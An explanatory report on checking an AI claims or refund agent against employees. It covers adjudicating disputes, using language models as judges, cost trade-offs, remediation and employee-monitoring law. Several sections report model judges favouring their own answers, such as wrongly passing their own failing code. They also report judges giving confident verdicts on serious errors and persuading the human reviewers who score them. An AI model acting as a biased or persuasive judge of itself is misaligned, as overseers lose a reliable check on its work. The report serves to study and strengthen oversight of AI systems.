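Ramp's *Policy Suggestions & the Policy Agent* describes a tool that looks for conflicting rules, missing cases, wording that needs more detail, and language that "unintentionally" sends many expenses to manual review. It draws on reviewers' feedback and on cases where the agent is unsure. Its stated purpose is to close the gap between what a company intends and what the agent can reliably determine. This is useful if the company had a clear intention but worded the rule unclearly. But sometimes the company wants a person to look at the case, so manual review is the intended result.

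Ramp argues in its engineering post that policy wording that confuses a language model would probably confuse a person too. The results of Nakamura and colleagues lend this some support, but the researchers also recommend leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since the wording may not be the cause of its confusion. Before rewriting a clause because the agent struggles with it, the company should check whether employees also disagree about what it means.

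The easiest way to get agreement is to replace a judgement with something anyone can check. If the shop changed "unused condition" to "seal unbroken", the agent and the employees would agree almost every time, but they would also refuse a customer who broke the seal and found a cracked screen. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear cases into one category can raise agreement while making the result less valid.

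To guard against this, the owner can write down the clause's purpose before anyone drafts a replacement. For "unused condition", that might be "we can sell the item again as new, or it was faulty when it arrived". The shop can then apply the new wording to old tickets and read every one whose outcome changes. If the seal rule turns 25 refunds into refusals and 20 of those items arrived broken, the new wording is worse than the old, even if the agent and the employees now agree.

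## Can another AI system be the adjudicator?

Rereading old tickets each time the wording changes adds to an already heavy workload. At ten minutes a claim, the insurer with 1,400 disputed claims needs about 233 hours of an adjudicator's time, or twice that if two people judge each claim. Language models are much faster. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models in five weeks for *Reliability without Validity*. AI developers already use models as judges, mostly to compare the output of other models, and call the method "LLM-as-a-judge".

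On current evidence, a model judge is useful for sorting disputes but should not make the final decision on most of them, mainly because it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Setting up a model judge

A model can go through the same blind review as a human adjudicator. It reads the refund rule and the ticket, writes down its own decision, then sees the two decisions labelled A and B and picks one of the seven verdicts. Software can add two automatic checks:

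1. The model copies out the line of the rule and the fact in the file that settle the matter. An ordinary program checks that both passages appear word for word in the documents.
2. A fresh session repeats the task with A and B swapped. If the verdict changes, the case goes to a person.

The first check catches invented quotations, but not real quotations that fail to support the verdict. For example, the model might quote the 30-day limit correctly and then count from the wrong date.

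### Preference for its own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. A high self-ranking alone would not show bias, because a model that writes the best answers ought to rank itself first.

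All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models who had written each answer reduced the average from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so hiding the source gave little protection. The physicians' blind review was still incomplete, so the study doesn't show how often the bias led to a wrong ranking.

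Strict criteria do not remove the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code written by an unrelated model. A likely explanation is that a model that misunderstood the task when writing the code misunderstands it again when checking.

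Some earlier reports of self-preference were probably exaggerated. A weak judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models mostly favour their own answers because those answers are better. But when strong models were wrong, they favoured themselves more often than weaker models did. This is a serious drawback in a judge of disputes, because the agent's mistakes are concentrated in the disputed cases.

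A model adjudicating between an agent and an employee may also prefer text written by any model to text written by a person. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested this by asking models and people to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 choices from the published version of that study, in which five models each judged text from all five. The models chose model-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. They showed no detectable extra preference for their own text (1.9 points, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

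If this holds for current models, choosing a judge from a different developer will not make it neutral between the agent and the employee. The five models date from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Żatuchin also suggests why some studies find that models prefer their own text and others don't. Two descriptions of a toaster contain the same facts, so only the style differs. When a model answers a question, its text also contains its conclusion, and it may favour that text because it would reach the same conclusion again. This applies to refund decisions, so putting both decisions into a short form removes most of the style but leaves this second reason for preference. Żatuchin reports that in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured self-preference against trusted judgements, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third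 to a half.

### Mistakes shared with the agent

In the earlier example of 1,000 tickets, the agent was right in 95 of the 140 disputes and the employee in 45. Suppose the company uses a second copy of the agent as the judge. The copy is right on 95% of all tickets, so it would do well in a general test. But if it decides every ticket as the agent did, it will side with the agent in all 140 disputes.

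| Judge | Agent's 95 wins upheld | Employee's 45 wins upheld | Disputes the agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Wrong in 10% of disputes, whoever is right | about 86 | about 41 | 64% |
| Same, but repeats half of the agent's mistakes | about 86 | about 23 | 77% |
| Copy of the agent | 95 | 0 | 100% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary tickets is a poor predictor of its accuracy on disputes. The company needs to know how often the judge sides with the employee when the employee is right.

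Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among the more accurate models. A company that picks the best available agent and the best available judge may therefore get two systems that make similar mistakes.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

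$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten judges this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

### Order and length

Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Yet Qwen was among the most consistent judges when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Getting the same verdict from repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the verdict is right. On a harder set of questions, the typical share of verdicts that changed with the order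 rose from 9% to 17%. Swapping the order takes little effort and should be routine, especially on difficult cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and its chance of winning. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, though longer medical answers may also be more complete. *The Unreliable Judges* separated the effect of length from that of completeness by pairing answers with the wrong questions. Long answers kept their high scores from the AI judges, but short ones did not. An agent's three paragraphs would have an unfair advantage over an employee's "known batch, ok to refund", which is another reason to use the short form.

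### Confident verdicts on unclear rules

The shop whose 30-day limit had no defined start date would be a good test of a model judge. The correct verdict was "ambiguous rule", but a judge that counts from the order date, as the agent did, would rule for the agent every time while quoting the rule accurately.

Asking the model how sure it is will probably not reveal the problem. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three older models answered patients' questions about scan reports and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. They rated their confidence at 8 or more for 88% of their serious errors, and confidence hardly tracked accuracy. These models were answering questions rather than judging disputes, but an AI judge's stated confidence needs the same scrutiny.

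Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Pombal and colleagues found that low agreement between judges helped identify the criteria most prone to self-preference. The company should also test the judge on tickets that people have already traced to an ambiguous rule, and count any verdict for one side as a mistake.

### How researchers check model judges

The validation closest to office work comes from *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on simulated hospital administration, such as appealing an insurer's refusal to pay. Ordinary code performs 1,177 of its 1,698 checks, including whether the agent entered the right member number. GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which mostly concern free text.

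To check the judge, the researchers drew 30 cases that it had passed and 30 that it had failed. Two people reviewed each case without seeing the judge's verdict. Equal samples are useful because if a judge passes 90% of cases, a random sample of 60 would contain only about six cases that it failed. The company then has to weight the results to match the actual proportions of passed and failed cases.

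The judge matched 112 of the 120 human reviews (93.3%), and the two reviewers agreed with each other on 56 of the 60 cases (also 93.3%). In the four cases where the reviewers split, the judge had to disagree with one of them, which accounts for four of its eight mismatches. The other four must have come from two cases in which both reviewers disagreed with the judge. The judge therefore matched the reviewers in 54 of the 56 cases on which they agreed.

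The result is strong, but all 60 cases came from Claude Opus 4.6, a competitor's model. The sample therefore could not show whether GPT-5.4 was more lenient toward its own model's work, an important gap because GPT-5.4 also judged agents built on GPT-5.4. Checking a note against a list of requirements is also simpler than deciding which of two plausible refund decisions was right.

A high percentage can also be nearly meaningless. In the Münster eye clinic, a judge that always sided with the specialist would have matched the seniors in 60 of 72 disputes, or 83%, without looking at a scan. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa first. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

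$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The lazy judge in Münster would score 0. The judge in *HEALTHADMINBENCH* would score about 0.87, because chance agreement in its evenly split sample is 50%.

How well a model matches human judgment also depends on which people it is compared with. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, had the model o3 and 468 crowdworkers score 900 chatbot responses for how well they left users in control of their own decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Averaging the scores of about five people evens out their individual differences, so a consistent model can easily come closer to the average than a typical worker does. The researchers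 say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. A refund dispute calls for the judgment of a senior specialist rather than a crowdworker.

Model judges did much worse when compared with specialists in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 149 physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions in their own specialties, and three of the systems judged the same pairs. Physicians and models generally agreed on the best system but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, agreement with the physicians averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the models' judgments did not fix the disagreement, with an average of −0.07. The models also reported more lopsided wins than the physicians did.

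With only four systems, a few close results can greatly change a ranking. OpenEvidence, which made the winning system, also supplied the questions and ran the survey. Neither point explains why GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so much more favourably than the physicians did.

### When the human reviewers are wrong

Agreement with human reviewers is weak evidence that an AI judge is accurate, because the judge scores higher when it repeats the reviewers' mistakes than when it avoids them. Employees' decisions are a poor answer key for the same reason.

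Shin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of answers about scan reports. Three radiologists scored 1,200 answers without seeing its scores, and each agreed with it on about 89%. Individual radiologists had initially missed an average of 12.4% of the deficiencies, so some of the judge's apparent errors may have been the radiologists' mistakes.

A panel of those three and a senior colleague then settled the disputed cases. The judge agreed with the final decisions on 90.5% of all 1,200 answers. It was too strict on 102 and passed two with serious errors. Those two matter because the judge found serious errors in only about 1% of all the answers in the study, or roughly a dozen per 1,200.

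The panel read the judge's scores and reasons before deciding, and adopted its reasoning in about nine out of ten of the 65 disputed cases. The judge may have pointed out real errors that the radiologists had overlooked, or it may simply have persuaded them, as the coding agent did with the analysts in Anthropic's trial. We can't tell which from the 90.5% figure, because the judge influenced the decisions it was scored against.

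The company can avoid this problem by testing the judge on planted tickets whose correct answers are certain, like those used to check human adjudicators. It can make one by changing a delivery date in a file so that a correct refund decision becomes wrong, then check whether the judge marks the decision as wrong.

### When the agent knows more than the adjudicator

Sometimes no available person can judge the whole case. Suppose an insurer's employee approves an $18,000 claim for a burst pipe, but an AI agent rejects it after comparing the file with 30,000 earlier claims and a 400-page engineering report. The agent gives four reasons: a photograph also appears in a claim from last year, the policy excludes gradual leaks, the invoice counts the same labour twice, and the corrosion shows that the pipe had leaked for months.

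An adjudicator can still check much of this:

- **The cited facts.** Anyone can open last year's claim and compare the photographs.
- **The rule.** The adjudicator can read the exclusion and the paragraphs around it, in case an exception applies.
- **The calculation.** A spreadsheet will show whether the invoice counts the labour twice.
- **Later evidence.** A plumber can cut open the pipe, if the insurer has kept it.

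The adjudicator cannot assess the corrosion argument, so the insurer should spend its money on having the plumber or a metallurgist assess it. It also helps to ask whether the refusal would stand without that argument. If the duplicate photograph has an innocent explanation and the invoice error is worth only $600, the decision depends entirely on the corrosion.

An agent can pass these checks because every fact it cites is true, yet still have left out the one that matters. A faulty citation also doesn't prove the decision wrong. For example, the breast-screening AI sometimes marked the wrong place on the mammogram of a woman who did have cancer.

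Contradictions offer another way to find errors without an answer key. If the agent says in one session that the pipe leaked for months and in another that it failed suddenly, at least one statement is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses this principle but also shows that it misses mistakes that models share and make consistently. If the agent and the judge consistently misunderstand corrosion in the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

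When a type of dispute recurs, the insurer can pay to check who was right in a sample of cases. For example, it could send a plumber to inspect a random 50 of the claims that only the agent refused as gradual leaks. If the agent is right about 45 of them, the insurer has good reason to trust its refusals of this kind, even though no adjudicator could follow its reasoning.

### Final judge or sorter?

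An AI adjudicator can act as a final judge, which closes every dispute, or as a sorter, which closes the apparently easy ones and sends the rest to people. A sorter may waste people's time by sending them cases they didn't need to see, as happened in the Doctronic study, where a language model had labelled many identical diagnoses as mismatches. Closing a dispute with the wrong verdict is a worse mistake, because nobody will look at it again.

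People need to review a random sample of the disputes that the sorter was sure about, as well as the uncertain ones, because AI judges can share confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

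For the insurer's 1,400 disputes, two AI judges from different developers, neither of which made the agent, might assess each claim in both orders. If all four verdicts match on 1,000 claims and the quotations are accurate, people would review the other 400 and a random 100 of the 1,000, without knowing which are which. Those 500 reviews would take about 83 hours, compared with 233 for all 1,400.

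Suppose the models decided 650 of the 1,000 claims for the agent and 350 for the employee. In the sample of 100, people overturn eight verdicts, seven that favoured the agent and one that favoured the employee. The models therefore gave the agent about six wins too many per hundred, so the agent's corrected total is about 590. Based on the same sample, roughly 80 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 150.

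That uncertainty is acceptable if the insurer only wants to know who was right more often, but not if each verdict decides whether a customer gets $18,000. A model could reasonably have the final word on small disputes under a clear rule, provided that the sample shows few errors and no bias towards the agent. Many of those disputes depend on a date or a sum, which ordinary code can check more reliably.

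The sampling has to continue for as long as the company uses the sorter. Norman and colleagues warn that developers update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it, so a judge that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June.

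## What should the verdicts change?

The insurer's adjudicators found that the agent was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the claims staff. That advantage doesn't justify letting the agent take over if the mistakes it would add are much more expensive than the ones it would prevent.

### When the more accurate side costs more

Across the insurer's 1,400 disputes, the agent alone was right on about 840 and the employee alone on about 420. Suppose a wrong decision costs $40 on average in the first group and $200 in the second. Switching from the employees' decisions to the agent's would then have two effects:

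- It would prevent 840 mistakes, saving 840 × $40 = $33,600.
- It would add 420 mistakes, costing 420 × $200 = $84,000.

The insurer would make 420 fewer mistakes but lose $50,400. The agent wins twice as many disagreements as the employees, so it saves money only if the mistakes it adds cost less than twice as much, on average, as the ones it prevents, but here they cost five times as much.

The agent might still be cheaper overall, because it also saves staff time. The loss averages $5.04 a claim over 10,000 claims, and ten minutes of an employee's time may well cost more than that. But the cost of a mistake should include what the customer loses. A wrongly refused claim saves the insurer money at the customer's expense, so a calculation based only on the insurer's accounts would favour an agent that refuses everything.

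The insurer doesn't have to choose between the agent and the staff for every claim. Here are the same disputes split by type of claim:

| Type of claim | Only agent right | Only employee right | Effect of using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | 525 at $30 | 105 at $40 | saves $11,550 |
| Lost baggage | 210 at $50 | 105 at $60 | saves $4,200 |
| Water damage | 105 at $70 | 210 at $350 | costs $66,150 |
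| All | 840 at $40 | 420 at $200 | costs $50,400 |

The agent should handle windscreen claims, and staff should keep handling water damage. Baggage is less clear because its figures come from only 45 reviewed disputes, and the $4,200 estimate has a margin of error of nearly $5,000 either way, even assuming every mistake in a group costs the same. The insurer should review more baggage disputes before deciding.

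It should also choose the claim types before seeing the results, because among twenty narrow categories the agent will do better in a few by luck. Each type has to be recognisable when the claim arrives. Nobody can route claims by whether they have a hidden exception, though it would be sensible to keep those from the agent, because the exception is discovered only after someone investigates.

Kaizo's *Shadow Scoring* also recommends launching in stages. It is a blog post from a company that sells software for grading customer-service conversations, and it offers opinion rather than research. It advises writing down the launch test before the shadow run starts and beginning with questions that have a checkable answer. Kaizo suggests judging each criterion on at least about thirty conversations where that criterion applies, which is low for a decision to launch. Even if all thirty decisions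 were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

### Matching the remedy to the verdict

Each of the seven verdicts calls for a different response:

| Verdict | What to change |
|---|---|
| Agent wrong | Fix the agent's instructions or model, or stop it deciding this type of case |
| Employee wrong | Correct the customer's case, and consider training if colleagues make the same mistake |
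| Both wrong | Correct the case, then look for the same mistake among agreed cases |
| Both acceptable | Usually nothing, unless customers should all get the same option |
| Different information | Give the agent the missing record, or send such cases to staff |
| Ambiguous rule | Have the rule's owner rewrite it before retraining anyone |
| Recording error | Correct the record, and the form if it invites the mistake |

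Whether to fix the agent or restrict it depends partly on the pattern of its mistakes. In Kaizo's view, errors in one direction usually come from a threshold or a piece of wording and are quick to correct, while errors in both directions on the same question have no simple fix. An agent that keeps refusing valid windscreen claims may need one clearer instruction. If it refuses some valid claims and pays some invalid ones for no visible reason, restricting it is safer. The insurer should test any fix on fresh claims, since an instruction that prevents wrong refusals can easily cause wrong payments.

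When an agent lacks information, giving it wider access is not always the best remedy. The online shop would do better to post product notices in a record that both the agent and the employees can read. If it gave the agent access to the team chat, where the notice about faulty coffee grinders appeared, the agent would also read rumours, jokes and private details about customers.

### Do past customers get their money back?

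Suppose ten of the insurer's 200 reviewed disputes arose because staff applied the $50 baggage deductible to each suitcase instead of once per claim. Each reviewed dispute represents seven disputes, so staff underpaid about 70 customers during the run. If the run lasted three months and staff have been making this mistake for two years, the insurer owes about 560 customers at least $28,000 in total.

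The argument for paying the customers is that the rule was clear, they lost money through no fault of their own, and the insurer now knows about it. If the insurer waits for complaints, only the few who noticed the deduction will get anything.

However, searching old files takes time, some records will be incomplete, and a company that reopens decisions whenever it learns something never really finishes a case. The case against reopening decisions is strongest when the rule was ambiguous. An employee who followed one reasonable reading of the old wording didn't make a mistake, so it is usually fair to apply the clarified rule only to future cases. The objection is much weaker when staff made a clear error, such as deducting the same $50 twice.

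The review will also find customers who received too much. Recovering that money is harder to justify, because they had no reason to doubt the payment and may have spent it.

In some sectors the company has a legal duty to consider remedying problems it finds. According to the FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026), guidance from the UK's financial regulator, a firm that finds a recurring problem, or finds that it has caused customers foreseeable harm, must assess whether remedial action is appropriate. The regulator's handbook covers customers who haven't complained and problems a firm identifies "from its complaints or otherwise", which would presumably include problems found in a shadow run.

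The FCA expects firms to ask what caused the harm, how long it has gone on, how many customers it may have affected and whether any of them are vulnerable. It does not always require compensation. In one of its examples of good practice, a firm traced a surge in complaints to a system change that had temporarily locked customers out of their accounts. The firm found no tangible harm and took no further action. In another, an investment provider investigated a complaint about one product and found that its own failure to carry out proper checks had cost many other customers money.

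US food assistance has a stricter rule. Under the eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits*, a state agency that discovers it has underpaid a household must restore the money automatically, even if the household never asked and no longer qualifies for benefits. But the agency does not restore benefits lost more than 12 months before the month it discovers the error. A household underpaid for years loses another month of benefits for each month the agency delays its review.

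Neither rule covers an online shop's refunds, where the answer depends on the contract and local consumer law.

An agent could help find the affected customers by deciding old cases again. *The Agent Backfill Problem*, a practitioner's opinion post on tianpan.co, discusses a similar situation, in which a new AI model contradicts decisions that an older one has already carried out. It distinguishes between listing what the new model would have decided and letting it act on the list, and warns that acting can do new harm, for example by sending people corrected medical or financial messages months later. It also recommends naming one person, before the next model launches, to decide which past decisions stay closed.

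The distinction matters just as much when people made the earlier decisions. The insurer's agent was right in only 60% of disputes, so if it automatically reversed every old decision it disagreed with, about four in ten of those changes would be wrong. A person should check the disagreements before the agent reverses any decisions. The insurer doesn't need the agent to find the claims affected by the suitcase error, because it can search for deductions of more than $50.

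### Verdicts about employees

In each of the 840 disputes that only the agent got right, an identifiable employee made a mistake, and some manager will want to see those mistakes sorted by employee.

Such a list would be mostly noise as a measure of individual performance. Suppose 25 employees handled the claims, and the 200 reviewed disputes include eight from each. Employees were wrong in 70% of those disputes, counting the ones where neither side was right. If all 25 were equally good, each would have about a 26% chance of being wrong in at least seven of their eight disputes, so about six would be expected to have a record that bad. The 70% is also the employees' error rate only in disputes, not over all claims.

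Punishing people for verdicts may also damage the evidence. Most research on this covers voluntary error reporting in hospitals and aviation, whereas a shadow run detects disagreements automatically. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that nurses feared discipline, blame from colleagues and losing their jobs if they filed incident reports.

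When colleagues score one another, the records can also look better than the work. In the RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), the radiologist Broder describes a department where doctors graded one another's readings and reported discrepancies in only 1% of them. Broder knew the figure was too low because she had found mistakes of her own that nobody had pointed out.

*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) describes a radiology department that replaced peer review scores with discussions of cases people could learn from. Submissions rose from 3 to 36 a month, and the number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35. Some of the increase probably reflects a broader definition of what to submit, since the old scheme collected "discrepancies" and the new one collected "learning opportunities".

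Evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion but has similar weaknesses. Denmark told an international aviation conference that flight safety reports had risen by more than 75% after a 2001 law protected the people who filed them from prosecution (ICAO's *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003)). The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may explain only part of the increase. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained 70 head nurses at an Egyptian hospital to respond fairly to mistakes. Afterwards, 400 staff nurses scored lower on a questionnaire about staying silent and higher on one about reporting errors, but the study had no comparison group.

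Employees in a shadow run can't hide a disagreement, but they control much of the information an adjudicator needs to understand it. Someone who expects punishment may stop writing down doubts, refuse every borderline claim or pass difficult ones to a supervisor. Kaizo warns that cooperation ends within a week once staff discover that a software test is being used to evaluate them. It offers no data for this, but the danger is plausible.

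Adjudicators may also go easy on colleagues. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors at a Stanford children's hospital were reluctant to hold a colleague responsible for an error when reviewing one another's cases. In an insurer's review, the same reluctance would produce too many verdicts of "both acceptable".

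The hospital separated the two purposes. Specialist committees now review cases to find problems in how the hospital works, without attributing them to individuals. If a case raises doubts about someone's competence or behaviour, a different group handles those doubts, and it hears the person's side if they concern competence. The committees reviewed about 207 cases a year and the separate groups handled about ten, so roughly 95% of the work concerned the system. (The paper gives 99.5%, which does not match its own counts.) Participants rated the new process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive, but the study did not measure whether care became safer.

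An insurer could do the same. Managers would see results by claim type and rule, while the coordinator kept the names so that someone could correct cases and offer help privately. The insurer should still investigate an employee who pays claims to a relative, but the investigators should gather their own evidence instead of relying on an adjudicator's two-line verdict.

### What employees have to be told

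The law also limits how a company can use the verdicts. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, defines monitoring broadly enough that recording and scoring employees' decisions would probably count. Employers must tell workers what they collect and why, and should normally ask for workers' views while planning the monitoring.

An employer that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer records network connections to see whether the office has enough desks. It should not reuse the data to manage performance unless it has a new lawful basis and can show that the new use is necessary and proportionate. An insurer that tells staff it is only testing an agent would have to meet the same conditions if it later wanted to use the verdicts in appraisals. Asking staff to agree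 usually won't be enough, because the ICO considers that workers are rarely free to refuse their employer.

If the insurer plans from the start to use verdicts for performance management, it will probably have to formally assess the risks to workers first. Workers should be able to see and challenge the results, and can generally request their own data. The ICO says that an employer that bans personal calls but in practice overlooks a few can't rely on the ban to justify monitoring. By analogy, a company would have a weak case if it disciplined an employee for leniency that managers had tolerated for years.

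The European Union's AI Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act's high-risk category includes AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

Whether a claims agent falls into this category depends on how the insurer intends to use it. *Employment*, the European Commission's page of examples, describes a courier company's system that spots labelling mistakes and tells only the employee in charge. The Commission places this system outside the category because it supports workers rather than evaluating them. A system that ranks workers by performance and uses the ranking to assign shifts falls inside the category. By that reasoning, an agent that only decides claims would probably not be high-risk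 as an employment system, but one that the insurer also uses to score its staff probably would be.

Removing names may help, because the Commission exempts a tool that audits anonymised past hiring decisions for bias without influencing them. According to Faegre Drinker, a system that profiles people's work performance cannot use that exemption.

The EU has postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An employer may have to act sooner, because other EU and national duties to inform or consult workers remain in force, as the European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms.

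Telling employees about a shadow run does not invalidate it. They need to know that it is happening, who will see the verdicts and how to challenge one, but they don't need to see the agent's decisions. Some may work more carefully during the run, which would make the staff look slightly better than usual. That would do much less harm than the loss of trust if they found out later.

### Turning verdicts into a test set

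The 400 claims that the insurer's adjudicators reviewed can also test the next version of the agent, provided the insurer saves what the agent saw at the time. The tianpan.co post warns against reconstructing it later, since documents, customer accounts and software will have changed. Each saved case needs:

- the customer's message and every record the agent retrieved, copied exactly
- the versions of the agent, its instructions and the company's rule
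- the original decisions, the adjudicated answer and the reason for it
- the number of claims the case represents.

The record should keep the employee's decision and add the adjudicated answer next to it. Kaizo advises against ever changing the employee's original decision after the AI disagrees, because a benchmark corrected in hindsight measures nothing. That is right if people correct only the decisions the AI disputes, but the insurer's adjudicators also reviewed claims on which the AI and the employee agreed.

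Weighting each case by the number of claims it represents matters even more for testing a new version than it did for the original comparison. Suppose the new version corrects half of the old agent's 560 mistakes on disputed claims but makes 280 new mistakes on claims that the old agent and the employees both got right. Its accuracy is unchanged. The insurer reviewed one in seven disputed claims but one in 43 agreed ones, so the test set would include 40 of the corrections and only six or seven of the new mistakes. Without the weights, the new version would seem to have improved by about eight percentage points.

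The insurer also needs to withhold some of the cases from developers. If developers study all 400 and adjust the agent until it gets them right, a high score will show only that it handles those 400. The insurer could give developers half of each group and reserve the rest for testing, doubling the weights of the reserved cases to compensate.

A locked test set still goes out of date. A rule change can make a once-correct answer wrong, so the insurer should send every case that cites the changed rule back for adjudication. The set also won't include new products or new kinds of fraud. Adding a few dozen newly adjudicated claims each month, and retiring old ones that no longer resemble current work, helps keep it current.

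If the agent decides windscreen claims alone after launch, employees no longer decide the same claims, so adjudicators have no new disputes to review. The insurer can still send a random 2% of those claims to employees who don't see the agent's decision. Adjudicators can then review the disputes and some of the agreed cases, as before.

The saved cases contain personal information about customers and sometimes employees. The ICO says employers must not keep monitoring data longer than they need it, while the AI Act requires companies using high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. The insurer can delete employees' names from the test set once it has corrected the cases and dealt with any challenges, since the names aren't needed for testing.
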